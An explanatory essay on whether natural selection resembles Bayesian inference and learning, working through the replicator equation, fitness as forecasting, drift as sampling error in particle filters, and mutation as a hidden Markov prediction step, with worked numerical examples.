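# Natural selection and intelligent design as search processes, and whether evolution is a good model of learning

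## Two processes that produce design, and what it means to compare them

Natural selection and thinking designers both produce things that work. Birds have wings and so do aircraft, and in both cases the shape suits the job far too well for luck to explain it. Selection arrives at such shapes through differences in survival and reproduction, with nobody in charge. An engineer arrives at them by forming ideas about a problem, testing the ideas and planning ahead. ("Intelligent design" here means design by an agent that thinks, and not the creationist doctrine of that name.)

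People have long reasoned from one process to the other. Darwin argued from the breeding of domestic animals and plants to selection in the wild, though he told a correspondent in 1860 that the analogy made his hypothesis probable only "in some very slight degree". More recent writers use evolution as a model of how training shapes an AI system, or as evidence to forecast how hard machine intelligence is to build. Whether any of this reasoning is sound depends on how the two processes work and what we mean by calling them alike.

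### A flask of bacteria

Suppose a flask holds 1,000 bacteria of two strains in more broth than they can use. Each strain has its own genotype, the inherited variant that an organism carries. The 900 slow cells leave an average of two descendants each per hour, and the 100 fast cells leave three. These averages are the strains' fitness, the expected number of offspring that a genotype leaves. After an hour the flask holds 1,800 slow cells and 300 fast ones, so the fast strain has grown from 10% of the population to about 14%. It reaches 20% after two hours and about 86% after ten.

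The shares change because one strain multiplies faster. The cells in the flask don't compete for food, and nothing compares the strains. A strain's new share is its old share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness of the population (for the fast strain in the first hour, 10% × 3 ÷ 2.1). Only the ratio between the fitnesses matters, so the percentages would have been the same if the strains had left four and six descendants.

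In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) used a case of this kind to show how little natural selection requires. He reduced Darwin's scheme to three conditions: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in fitness. These conditions specify no mechanism of inheritance and require no struggle over scarce resources. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) calls Lewontin's version perhaps the most commonly cited summary of natural selection.

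Natural selection does not require cells. Lewontin describes experiments in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put a copying enzyme, the building blocks of RNA and a single RNA molecule into a test tube. The enzyme copied the molecule and then the copies, occasionally making a mistake, or mutation. Some mutants replicated faster than the original. When the researchers added a chemical that inhibits copying, ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, a mutant that began as one molecule in a thousand would become the majority within about forty minutes. Without the inhibitor, both kinds doubled every minute and the mutant had no advantage, so a genotype's fitness depends on its environment.

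The effect of chance is hard to see in large populations. The lecture notes *Population Genetics and Evolution* illustrate it with a population of five individuals of three types. At each step, one individual reproduces and its offspring replaces another individual. After seven steps, one type has died out and another has nearly taken over. This can happen without any type having an advantage. Biologists call such random change in frequencies genetic drift, and it occurs because a finite population is a finite sample. When one variant has replaced all the others, it has reached fixation, and selection has nothing to act on until mutation supplies a new variant. Mutation is slow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Population Genetics* (2006) gives typical estimates of about one in a million per gene copy per generation.

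Sexual species add recombination, the mixing of two parents' genes. An animal may inherit a good variant of one gene alongside a bad variant of another. Recombination can separate them, so some of its offspring receive the good variant without the bad one. This seldom happens when the two genes sit close together on a chromosome, but when they are far apart or on different chromosomes, half of the sex cells that carry the good variant lack the bad one.

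### An engineer with a faulty pump

Suppose an engineer's new pump delivers too little water. She thinks of three possible explanations and, before examining anything, gives each a probability, called its prior. She then fits a gauge at the inlet and finds that the pressure there is low. For each explanation, she asks how probable that reading would be if the explanation were true. This probability is the explanation's likelihood. She multiplies each prior by its likelihood, then divides each product by the sum of the three products so that the results add up to one. Each result is a posterior, the probability she should now give that explanation.

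| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of low inlet pressure | Product | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worn rotor | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Blocked inlet | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Weak motor | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

This procedure is Bayesian updating, and its arithmetic has the same form as that of the flask. But updating is a small part of what the engineer does. She chose to measure the inlet pressure because the result would distinguish between her three explanations. If all three had fitted badly, she could have thought of a fourth. When she redesigns the inlet, she can work out on paper that a wider one would draw in air, and reject it before anyone builds it.

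She can also hand part of the work to a procedure that does no thinking. Suppose that a computer model of the pump has adjustable numbers (parameters) for the blade angle and the inlet width, and that it calculates an error E, the gap between the flow she wants and the flow she gets. Gradient descent works out how steeply E changes with each parameter and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it:

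new value = old value − η × (slope of E with respect to that parameter)

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. If the error falls by four units per degree of blade angle and rises by one unit per millimetre of inlet width, a single step with η = 0.1 increases the angle by 0.4 degrees and narrows the inlet by 0.1 millimetres. The program recalculates the slopes and repeats.

Developers use variants of gradient descent to train neural networks with billions of parameters. The method doesn't fit neatly on either side of the comparison. It is closer to natural selection than to engineering because it works without hypotheses or plans. But every change it makes is based on information about which direction would improve the model, while mutation occurs without such information.

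### Small targets in large spaces

In 2008 Hanson, an economist, and Yudkowsky, a theorist of artificial intelligence, debated in writing how fast machines might come to improve themselves. In one essay, Yudkowsky classes both natural selection and human intelligence as optimisation processes. An optimisation process is any process that reliably reaches a small, highly ranked part of a large search space. The search space contains every candidate that the process could in principle produce.

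Yudkowsky gives the example of a car, whose parts, if put together at random, would almost certainly not carry anybody anywhere. A working car is therefore extremely improbable relative to a random draw from all the arrangements of those parts, but it becomes probable once something exists that builds cars. For natural selection, the target region contains efficient replicators, and for human beings it contains whatever they happen to value, which is much more complicated.

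He also proposes a way to measure such a process. The measure takes the fraction of all possibilities that rank at least as high as the outcome, and counts how many times the whole space must be halved to reach that fraction. Each halving is one bit. Suppose the pump involves twenty yes-or-no design choices and only one combination works. There are 2²⁰ combinations, slightly over a million, so a process that finds the right one has exerted twenty bits of optimisation. The score doesn't depend on how the process found it, so a machine that built and tested every combination would score the same as an engineer who reasoned her way to the answer. It does depend on how one counts the possibilities and ranks them, which is easy for twenty yes-or-no choices but not for all possible organisms.

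Yudkowsky qualifies the ranking by noting that neither evolution nor human beings have a consistent utility function, meaning a single scale of value that all their results or choices would follow. Calling them optimisation processes is therefore an approximation. Lewontin reports a case from house mice that shows how serious this caveat is for natural selection. Certain gene variants are over-represented among the successful sperm of males that carry one copy, but mice with two copies die or are sterile. Where the effect is sterility, a small population dies out if every animal comes to have two copies. Selection therefore favours these variants among sperm but acts against them among animals and populations, so no single ranking of mouse genotypes describes what selection is doing. The concept of optimisation still captures a real similarity between evolution and human design, which is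 that both produce results that a random draw would almost never give. It doesn't settle whether they are alike in any other way.

### Three things "the analogy holds" can mean

Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which one system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements are alike. She adds that analogies invite people to carry inferences from one set to the other. Someone who claims that selection is like learning may therefore mean that the same equation describes both, that the same causal mechanism produces both, or that knowledge of one justifies predictions about the other. It is easy to prove the claim about equations and then assume, without further argument, that the predictions are justified.

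A wire and a water pipe show why that fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives them as the standard example of a shared equation. Ohm's law says that the voltage difference along a wire equals the current times a constant, the resistance. Poiseuille's law has the same form, with the pressure difference along a pipe equal to the flow rate times a constant. If the radius of each is doubled, the wire's resistance falls to a quarter, because it varies inversely with cross-sectional area. The pipe's resistance falls to a sixteenth, because the fluid drags against the wall and flows much more freely far from it. An engineer who reasoned from the wire to the pipe would overestimate the wider pipe's resistance by a factor of four, even though both laws are correct.

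Resistance enters the shared equation only as a number, and the mechanisms that set that number differ between electrical circuits and water pipes. Predictions about the terms of the equation do carry over. Doubling the voltage doubles the current, and doubling the pressure doubles the flow, as long as the flow stays smooth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that engineers have even used water flowing through pipes to predict the stresses in a structure under twisting forces, because the quantity they wanted had an exact counterpart in the water model. So a shared equation can support a prediction, but sharing an equation is not enough by itself.

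The philosopher Mary Hesse held that we can safely predict that two systems share a further feature only if the features already known to match are causally connected to it. This is probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, based on a list of properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory. He had no causal theory connecting them, and he asked for an experiment to test the prediction. The philosopher John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, doubts that any general template can sort good analogies from bad ones, since resemblance alone would allow too many inferences and each refinement of the rule still requires some judgement. In his view, whether an analogy supports an inference depends on facts about the particular case.

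Arguments about learning machines have made this mistake. Yudkowsky's essay *Failure by Analogy* discusses the hope that neural networks would be intelligent because they are parallel and distributed, like the human brain. An earthworm's brain is parallel and distributed too. Neural networks have since become very capable, but the argument is still bad because it applies equally to any neural network. A reader who commented on the essay defended analogy as a way to generate guesses, which seems harmless enough if somebody checks them.

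Hanson objected to the choice as Yudkowsky had framed it. In the passage that Yudkowsky quotes in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, he replies that analogy and causal modelling are only two of many ways to reason through abstractions. That seems right, and "optimisation process" is itself an abstraction. An abstraction is useful for a given question if it keeps the details on which the answer depends. For natural selection and learning, those details mostly concern five features of the process:

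- **Reweighting:** how the process shifts weight among the candidates it already has, as the flask shifts the shares of two strains and the engineer shifts her confidence among three explanations.
- **Source of candidates:** whether new candidates come from blind variation, without regard to whether they will help, or from informed proposals that draw on knowledge of the problem or of past failures.
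- **Credit assignment:** how the process works out which parts of a system caused its success or failure. A bacterium's genes all live or die with the cell, whereas gradient descent computes a separate correction for each parameter.
- **Speed:** how much information about what works the process can accumulate in a generation or a trial.
- **Foresight:** whether the process can accept something worse now for the sake of something better later. The engineer can leave her pump in pieces for a week while she rebuilds it, but a line of bacteria has to survive and reproduce at every step.

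The shared equation covers reweighting. The other four depend on mechanism, as the resistance of the pipe does.

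## Selection's change in frequencies and Bayes' rule

For a population like the one in the flask, biologists write the arithmetic that it shares with the faulty pump as the replicator equation:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ × wᵢ ÷ w̄

Here xᵢ is the frequency of type i in this generation, xᵢ′ is its frequency in the next, and wᵢ is its fitness. The mean fitness w̄ is the sum of xⱼ × wⱼ over all the types. Bayes' rule for a hypothesis Hᵢ and a piece of evidence E is:

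P(Hᵢ | E) = P(Hᵢ) × P(E | Hᵢ) ÷ P(E)

where P(E) is the sum of P(Hⱼ) × P(E | Hⱼ) over all the hypotheses. The terms match one for one.

| Replicator equation | Bayes' rule |
| --- | --- |
| Frequency before selection, xᵢ | Prior, P(Hᵢ) |
| Fitness, wᵢ | Likelihood, P(E \| Hᵢ) |
| Mean fitness, w̄ | Overall probability of the evidence, P(E) |
| Frequency after selection, xᵢ′ | Posterior, P(Hᵢ \| E) |

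Suppose three types have frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and fitnesses of 1, 2 and 4. Suppose also that three hypotheses have priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that the evidence has likelihoods of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 under them.

| | Frequency or prior | Fitness | Frequency × fitness | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.263 |
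| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.316 |
| C | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.421 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 1.9 | | 0.38 | 1.000 |

The results agree because each fitness is five times the corresponding likelihood, and the five cancels in the division. Fitnesses can exceed one, unlike likelihoods, but because only their ratios matter, dividing them all by a large enough number puts them in the range of likelihoods without changing the result.

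*Universal Darwinism As a Process of Bayesian Inference* (Campbell, 2016) describes a machine that does this calculation with beads. Francis Galton, Darwin's cousin, built it for a lecture on heredity in 1877. Beads in the top compartment stand for the parents' traits. They fall past a partition cut to the shape of the fitness curve, and those that land behind it drop out of sight. The rest collect in a third compartment as the next generation. Statisticians now use the device to teach Bayes' theorem, with the top compartment as the prior and the partition as the likelihood.

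### Which is the special case

Cosma Shalizi and Marc Harper independently published the match between the equations in 2009. Shalizi, a statistician, wanted to know what happens to a Bayesian's beliefs when every hypothesis she considers is false. In *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009), he proves that under certain conditions her confidence still concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth. He reports that he first found the results by thinking of hypotheses as replicators in a population. Harper's *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2010), first posted in 2009, gives a term-by-term dictionary like the one above and acknowledges Shalizi's independent discovery. According to the blog post *Bayesian inference and natural selection*, the mathematician John Baez also noticed the match, for the frequencies of gene variants.

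Shalizi, who announced his paper in a post called *Bayes < Darwin-Wallace* (2009), argues that Bayesian updating is an especially simple case of replicator dynamics, and that the reverse does not hold because a type's fitness can depend on how common the various types are. But the likelihood of a gauge reading, given that the inlet is blocked, doesn't depend on how probable the engineer thinks a worn rotor is.

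Suppose birds learn to look for whichever colour of moth is common, so that each colour's fitness is 2 minus its own frequency. If 80% of the moths are grey and 20% are brown, grey has a fitness of 1.2 and brown 1.8. Grey falls to 73% in one generation and keeps falling towards 50%, where both colours have a fitness of 1.5. An engineer who updated her beliefs this way would be unreasonable. She would treat a gauge reading as weaker evidence for a blocked inlet just because she already suspected one, and she would drift towards 50% confidence however many readings she took.

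One can still force the moth example into the form of Bayes' rule. Akyıldız (2017), in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, does this by defining a "likelihood" that depends on the whole current distribution, and notes that likelihoods in Bayesian statistics don't depend on it. Harper instead shows that, in a continuous-time version of the equation, a population near a stable mix moves steadily closer to it, much as a Bayesian's beliefs approach the true distribution. But for the moths, the "truth" is the population's own 50:50 mix, not a fact about the outside world that they could have got right or wrong.

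*Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) points out that the replicator equation describes any proportional growth measured in shares. It therefore also covers things unrelated to biology or belief. Suppose three savings accounts hold £50, £30 and £20, and over the same period the first stays level, the second doubles and the third quadruples. Their shares of the total become 0.263, 0.316 and 0.421, but the accounts have not inferred anything. The paper adds that the match with Bayes' rule is exact only for selection without mutation in an infinite population, where chance plays no part.

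### What a genotype could be a hypothesis about

Some writers nevertheless hold that natural selection literally is Bayesian inference. Campbell defines Bayesian inference as any process that involves a Bayesian update, and argues that selection qualifies because its equations contain one. He thinks people resist this conclusion because they assume that only humans can infer. He wrote partly in reply to the biologist Steven Frank, whose own equations he considers Bayesian. In *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change*, Frank (2012) had described the analogy as "little more than a match of labels" and thought that it had not yet helped anyone understand selection.

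Campbell is right that inference doesn't need a human being, since a spam filter updates probabilities without one. But his argument from the form of the equation would also imply that the savings accounts are reasoning. It omits the fact that an inference is about something. Each of the engineer's hypotheses is a claim about the pump that is true or false whether or not she believes it, but it is much less clear what a grey moth could be a claim about.

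The change in frequencies can be read literally as a Bayesian inference about one animal. Suppose that fitness is the chance of surviving to adulthood, and that it is 0.2 for type A, 0.4 for type B and 0.8 for type C. A biologist picks a newborn at random without learning its type, and later hears that it survived. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is type C rises from 0.2 to 0.421, which is also type C's share of the survivors. The inference is valid, but the biologist makes it, and it is only about that animal's type. It doesn't show that the population has learnt anything about where it lives.

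For the strong reading to hold, each genotype would have to amount to a claim about the environment. Campbell suggests as much when he treats the genotype as a model of its surroundings and the living organism as an experiment that tests the model. Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp (2025), in *Redefining Fitness*, give the idea a precise form. They define the fitness of type s in environment e as

w(s, e) = α(e) × p(e | s)

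where p(e | s) is the probability that type s in effect assigns to environment e, and α(e) is a factor that is the same for every type. They want a definition of fitness that isn't circular. If "fitter" only means "left more offspring", then the statement that fitter types leave more offspring explains nothing, and a well-camouflaged butterfly that a bird happens to eat counts as unfit. Defining fitness as an expected number of offspring deals with the unlucky butterfly. Bettencourt and colleagues go further and want fitness to measure how well a type anticipates its environment.

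We can always write a single generation of selection in this form. It is harder across several environments, because the probabilities in a forecast have to add up to one. Suppose the fast bacteria leave 3 descendants in warm broth and 1.5 in cold, while the slow ones leave 2 and 1. Whatever factors we choose for warm and cold, the fast strain's two "probabilities" will add up to one and a half times the slow strain's, so the two sums can't both be one. The fast strain leaves more descendants because it is better at dividing, not because it is better at anticipating the temperature.

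Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026), in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, prove a general version of this. They study players and strategies, but the same algebra applies if types replace one player's strategies and environments replace the opponent's moves. If one type does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, no choice of factors turns both types' fitnesses into forecasts. With two types, this is the only obstacle. When there are more types than environments, almost no table of fitnesses can be turned into forecasts.

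A defender of the strong reading could add an environment that never occurs and let the slow strain's forecast give it the missing probability, so that the probabilities sum to one. But then the slow strain would be losing because its forecast gave probability to an event that corresponds to nothing in the flask, which seems a strange way to describe slow division. Many of the improvements selection makes are like faster division in that they help in nearly all conditions, as better enzymes and stronger shells do.

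### Seeds as bets

In some cases fitness does behave like a forecast. Suppose each plant of a species makes ten seeds, some that can grow only in wet years and the rest only in dry years. One genotype makes seven wet-year seeds and three dry-year seeds, and another makes five of each. In a wet year the first leaves seven offspring and the second leaves five, so fitness equals 10 × the fraction of seeds suited to the year. The factor α is 10, and the fractions correspond to forecasts of a 70% and a 50% chance of a wet year.

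If the two genotypes start out equally common, the 7:3 plants make up 7/12 of the population, or 58%, after one wet year. Now suppose a person gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that 70% of years are wet and that only half are. After one wet year, she should give the first hypothesis a probability of 58%. The numbers agree because the two genotypes correspond to two claims about the climate, and the weather is evidence about which is right.

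A gambler who practises proportional betting is in the same position as the plants. She stakes all her money in every round and divides it among the outcomes in proportion to how probable she thinks each one is. The bookmaker's payout takes the place of α. If several such gamblers bet against the same bookmaker, their shares of their combined money change according to Bayes' rule.

Bettencourt and colleagues work out how fast each type grows over a long run of environments. The average growth rate per generation, in natural logarithms, is

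(average of ln α) − H − D

H is the entropy of the environment, a measure of how unpredictable it is. D is the divergence between the true frequencies of the environments and the type's forecast. It is the average of ln(true frequency ÷ forecast) across environments, weighted by their true frequencies, and it is zero for a perfect forecast and positive for any other. The first two terms are the same for all types, so only differences in D affect which type wins. If 70% of years are wet, the 7:3 plants have a D of zero and multiply by about 5.4 in a typical year, while the 5:5 plants multiply by 5. If no genotype matches the climate exactly, the one with the smallest D takes over. This result is the counterpart of Shalizi's theorem about hypotheses that are all false.

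Bettencourt and colleagues also claim that the frequencies of the types come to match the frequencies of the environments. This doesn't follow for fixed types. In their example, each of two types has a fitness of 2 in the environment that suits it and 1/2 in the other. Suppose wet years suit one type, dry years suit the other, and 70% of years are wet. By their claim, the population should approach a 70:30 mix. But every wet year multiplies the ratio of wet types to dry types by four, and every dry year divides it by four. After ten years, seven of them wet, the ratio has grown 256-fold, and it keeps growing until the dry type has almost vanished. The seeds of the 7:3 plants do keep a 70:30 mix, because a single genotype makes both kinds.

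### Why a higher average can lose

The growth formula uses logarithms because a lineage multiplies from one generation to the next. As a result, a type with a higher average fitness can still lose in the long run. Suppose a steady type has a fitness of 1 every year, while a risky type has a fitness of 2 in good years and 0.4 in bad ones, and good and bad years are equally likely. The risky type's average fitness is 1.2, but its fitness over one good year and one bad year multiplies to 0.8, compared with 1 for the steady type.

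The risky type loses to the steady type. A good year and a bad year together multiply its numbers by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, while the steady type stays level. Long-run growth depends on the geometric mean of the yearly multipliers, which for two equally likely values is the square root of their product. The square root of 0.8 is about 0.89, so the risky type shrinks by an average of about 11% a year.

With a yearly average of 1.2, the risky type's expected size after 20 years is 1.2²⁰, or about 38 times its starting size. But most of that figure comes from a few very lucky histories. The risky type needs at least 12 good years out of 20 to come out ahead, and the chance of this is about one in four. Over 100 years it needs at least 57, and the chance is about one in ten.

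This depends on everybody having good and bad years together. If each individual's luck were independent, about half of a large population of the risky type would be lucky every year, so it would grow by 20% a year and win. In *Making the most of potential*, Edhan, Hellman and Nehama (2021) correctly conclude that in a randomly varying environment the population converges on the genotype with the highest expected logarithm of fitness, but they earlier write "highest expected fitness", which can mislead here.

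These two types can also be treated as forecasts, since neither does better in both kinds of year. The factors that make each type's probabilities add up to 1 are 2.67 for good years and 1.6 for bad ones. The steady type then corresponds to a 37.5% forecast of a good year, and the risky type to a 75% forecast. The true figure is 50%, and the steady type's forecast has the smaller divergence from it. The risky type would win if more than about 57% of years were good.

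An agent who maximises expected value would choose differently. Suppose an investor cares only about her expected wealth in pounds, and each year she can leave her money alone or take a gamble that multiplies it by 2 or 0.4 at even odds. She takes the gamble every year because each round multiplies her expected wealth by 1.2. She knows that after 20 years she will probably be poorer than when she started. She isn't making a mistake in probability, because Bayes' rule constrains her beliefs about the odds without determining what she should want.

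The plants show the same difference. If 70% of years are wet, a grower who wants the highest expected harvest next year should plant only wet-year seeds. That gives her an average of 7 plants per parent, against 5.8 from the 7:3 mix. But a genotype that made only wet-year seeds would die out in the first dry year.

So the match with Bayes' rule leaves out the distinction between beliefs and aims that thinking designers have. The engineer can be sure that a wider inlet would work and still reject it because it costs too much. In a population, fitness serves as both the likelihood and the payoff, so nothing in the replicator equation corresponds to an aim that could change while the evidence stayed the same.

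### A guarantee in hindsight

So far the environments have had stable frequencies. Selection also comes with a guarantee that holds for any sequence of environments, however erratic, and it comes from computer science. Imagine a woman who consults several experts every day and doesn't know which to trust. She gives each expert a weight, and every evening she updates the weights according to how the experts scored:

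new weight = old weight × e^(η × score) ÷ total

where η sets how strongly she reacts and the total makes the weights add up to one. This is the multiplicative weights algorithm. Her regret is the gap between her own total score and that of the single expert who turned out best. For suitable scores and a suitable η, her regret per day shrinks towards zero.

Edhan and colleagues explain that this algorithm becomes the replicator equation if one treats genotypes as experts and uses ln(w) ÷ η as the score. The algorithm's guarantee then means that, in the long run, an asexual population grows as fast, on average, as if it had consisted from the beginning only of whichever of its genotypes turned out best.

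Suppose the genotype that turns out best starts as one thousandth of the population. Its descendants will always number one thousandth as many as if the whole population had started with that genotype. The real population includes those descendants, so it can never fall more than a thousandfold behind. Over 1,000 generations, a thousandfold gap is a shortfall of about 0.7% per generation, and over a million generations the shortfall per generation is negligible.

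Bayesian updating has the same property, since it has the same form. Shalizi remarks that all but one of his main results would still hold if one replaced the likelihood with another measure of error, provided the average error settles down over time. This suggests to me that the theorems are about multiplicative reweighting, of which inference and selection are two examples. It also counts somewhat against Frank's verdict, because the match has led to proofs, even if the first of them were about statistics.

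The guarantee compares the population with the best single type, which can be a low standard. Edhan and colleagues give the example of two genotypes whose fitnesses, about 1.65 and 1.40, swap every hundred generations. Neither genotype takes over permanently, and the population keeps pace with either one alone. But a breeder who knew the schedule and switched genotypes at each change would have about 17 million times as many organisms after 200 generations.

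The guarantee also takes as given the fitnesses that actually occurred, which matters when fitness depends on the mix of types in the population. Let x be the share of cooperators, and suppose that cooperators have a fitness of 1 + 2x and cheats 2 + 2x. Cheats are always fitter than cooperators, so they spread, and the mean fitness falls from 3 when everyone cooperates to 2 when nobody does. The population's regret, measured with the fitnesses that occurred, is still small because cheats were the fitter type in every generation, even though a population of only cooperators would have kept a mean fitness of 3.

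Sex weakens the guarantee in another way. Edhan and colleagues show that when organisms with a single copy of each gene mix their genes freely, each gene follows its own replicator equation, and the population can settle on a combination that is only locally best. Suppose one gene has variants A and a, and another has variants B and b. The combination AB has a fitness of 2, ab has 3, and the mixed combinations have 1. If A and B each have a frequency of 80%, ab makes up 4% of the population. If the organisms reproduced by cloning, ab would take over. With free mixing, A is usually paired with B and has an average fitness of 1.8, compared with 1.4 for a. A and B therefore spread, and ab disappears even though it is the best combination.

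Even among clones, the standard for comparison is the best type already in the population. If every type is shrinking, a population that does as well as the best one still dies out.

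## What chance and mutation do to the match with Bayes' rule

The replicator equation leaves out chance. Suppose one cell in a population of a million acquires a mutation that raises its fitness by 1%. The equation multiplies the ratio of mutants to other cells by 1.01 every generation, so mutants make up half the population after about 1,390 generations. A Bayesian who starts with a prior of one in a million for a hypothesis, and repeatedly gets evidence that favours it by 1.01 to 1, reaches even odds after the same number of updates. In a real population, though, the mutation will probably disappear by chance within a few generations. It spreads to the whole population only about 2% of the time.

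### How good mutations disappear

Biologists often study drift with the Wright–Fisher model, in which a population of fixed size N replaces itself completely every generation. Each new individual copies a parent chosen at random, with fitter parents more likely to be chosen. If a variant has frequency f and fitness advantage s, each new individual inherits it with probability f(1 + s) ÷ (1 + fs). *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* uses this rule to simulate how gene variants spread.

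A new mutant has a frequency of 1/N, so it leaves an average of about 1 + s copies. In a large population, the actual number closely follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of rare, independent events. If s is 0.01, the average is 1.01 and the chance of leaving no copies is e^(−1.01), or 36%. Each copy then has a similar chance of leaving none in the next generation.

Let p be the chance that the mutant's line never dies out. The number of its offspring whose own lines survive also follows a Poisson distribution, with an average of (1 + s)p. The mutant's line dies out if that number is zero, so

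1 − p = e^(−(1 + s)p)

When p and s are small, the right-hand side is close to 1 − (1 + s)p + p²/2. Cancelling the matching terms leaves sp ≈ p²/2, so p ≈ 2s. A mutation with a 1% advantage therefore has about a 2% chance of surviving indefinitely. About 83% of such lines die out within ten generations. Loss becomes less likely as copies accumulate, because every copy's line would have to die out. With a hundred copies, the chance of that is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.

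Chance matters even more in smaller populations. A fuller approximation for the probability of fixation is (1 − e^(−2s)) ÷ (1 − e^(−2Ns)). In a population of ten, a mutation with no effect on fitness has a 10% chance of taking over, and a 1% advantage raises this only to about 11%. In a population of a hundred, a mutation that lowers fitness by 1% still takes over about 0.3% of the time, roughly a third as often as one with no effect.

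A run of unlucky gauge readings might also leave the engineer almost certain of the wrong explanation. But Bayes' rule only multiplies probabilities by likelihoods, so an explanation's probability can't fall to zero unless the explanation made the evidence impossible. Later readings can raise it again, however small it gets, whereas a mutation that has died out stays at zero frequency until it occurs again.

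### Drift as sampling error

Statisticians lose good hypotheses in the same way when they approximate a Bayesian calculation that is too large to do in full. One such approximation, the particle filter, replaces the list of probabilities with a limited number of samples, called particles. Suchow, Bourgin and Griffiths (2017), in *Evolution in Mind*, point out that its steps are those of the Wright–Fisher model with selection. Czégel, Giaffar and colleagues (2022), in *Bayes and Darwin*, include this equivalence in a wider comparison of Bayesian and evolutionary theory.

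Suppose the engineer diagnosing the faulty pump has a computer that holds ten particles. In line with her priors, six stand for a worn rotor, three for a blocked inlet and one for a weak motor. After the low pressure reading, the program weights each particle by its likelihood, then draws ten new particles from the old ones with chances in proportion to the weights. Each explanation's chance of being drawn equals the posterior the engineer worked out, but ten draws can only approximate those posteriors. Each draw has about a 3% chance of giving a weak motor, so there is a 74% chance that none of the new particles stands for one. If that happens, no later reading can bring that explanation back.

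On this reading, drift is sampling error, and a finite population approximates what an infinite one would do. This works well for variants that are already common. With 10,000 particles, about 294 of the new ones would represent a weak motor, and the chance of losing them all would be negligible. It works much less well for a new mutation, which starts as a single copy however large the population is. The mutation's chance of spreading through the population is approximately 2s, which doesn't depend on the population size, N. A larger population helps only because the same mutation arises more often, and with a 2% chance each time, it must arise about fifty times on average before it spreads.

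Statisticians can also reduce the noise, which organisms can't do. A method called systematic resampling rounds each particle's expected number of copies up or down to a neighbouring whole number. A mutant with an expected 1.01 copies would then leave one or two, so it could never die out as long as it stayed fitter than average. The loss of 98% of these mutations therefore comes from how much luck there is in reproduction, not simply from the sample being finite.

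In *Genealogical processes of non-neutral population models under rapid mutation*, Koskela, Jenkins and colleagues (2024) study a single mathematical system that covers both biological populations and particle filters. They note that biologists are usually interested in populations where selection has a large effect. In particle filters, selection is "something of a mechanism of last resort", which corrects for the inability to sample from the right distribution directly, and many improvements to the algorithms are ways to limit its impact.

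The equivalence has still been useful for building models. Suchow and colleagues treat visual memory as a particle filter. While a person looks at a shape, the evidence keeps the particles close to it. Once the shape is gone, there is no evidence to keep them there, so they drift and the person forgets. A version with 48 particles fits data on how many objects people still remember after several seconds. Csillag, Giaffar and colleagues (2025), in *From Bayes to Darwin*, simulate groups of units and select the groups for accurate Bayesian inference. Darwinian evolution then emerges among the units inside each group. Organisms, unlike these groups, are not generally selected for accurate inference.

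Czégel and colleagues go further and suggest that the mix of types in a population optimally encodes the regularities of a changing environment, and so predicts future environments. That doesn't follow from the equivalence alone. A particle filter predicts well only if its likelihoods and its assumption about how the world changes are both right. Mutation is the counterpart of that assumption in a population.

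### Mutation as an assumption that the world changes

Plain Bayesian updating moves probability among hypotheses only according to the evidence, but mutation turns one type into another regardless of the evidence. Akyıldız shows in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* that selection and mutation together instead match a calculation used for hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model describes something that can't be observed directly, changes from step to step with fixed probabilities, and produces evidence at each step.

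Suppose the engineer's pump has a hidden valve that is either stuck or free, and each night there is a 10% chance that it switches state. One morning she thinks the two states are equally likely, then takes a reading that is three times as probable if the valve is stuck as if it is free. By Bayes' rule, she is now 75% confident that it is stuck. Allowing for a change overnight, the probability that it will be stuck tomorrow is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

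Suppose types A and B are equally common in a population, A is three times as fit as B, and 10% of each type's offspring mutate into the other type.

| | Engineer's confidence that the valve is stuck | Share of type A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| After the reading, or after selection | 75% | 75% |
| After allowing for overnight change, or after mutation | 70% | 70% |

In general, if the replicator equation gives type j the frequency yⱼ after selection, mutation then gives type i the new frequency

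xᵢ′ = the sum of yⱼ × Qⱼᵢ over all types j

where Qⱼᵢ is the probability that an offspring of type j is of type i. In the hidden Markov model, Qⱼᵢ is the probability that the world moves from state j to state i. A census taken after mutation corresponds to the engineer's forecast for tomorrow, which statisticians call the prediction step. A census taken after selection corresponds to her belief about today, which they call filtering. Pathiraja and Wacker (2025), in *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics*, extend the match to traits that vary continuously and change in continuous time.

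Mutation therefore has the same effect as a belief that the world may change. If the engineer thought the valve could never switch, the same reading every day would make her practically certain that it was stuck. Because she allows for a 10% chance of change, her morning confidence levels off at about 86%. Type A's share likewise levels off at about 86%, however long it stays the fitter type.

Akyıldız uses "learning" to mean estimating something fixed from all the data, and concludes that evolution is more like tracking. Under mild conditions, the past's influence on a filter decays exponentially, so the current mix of types may reflect only recent environments. Mutation rates may themselves evolve, but he argues that this could still be a form of tracking.

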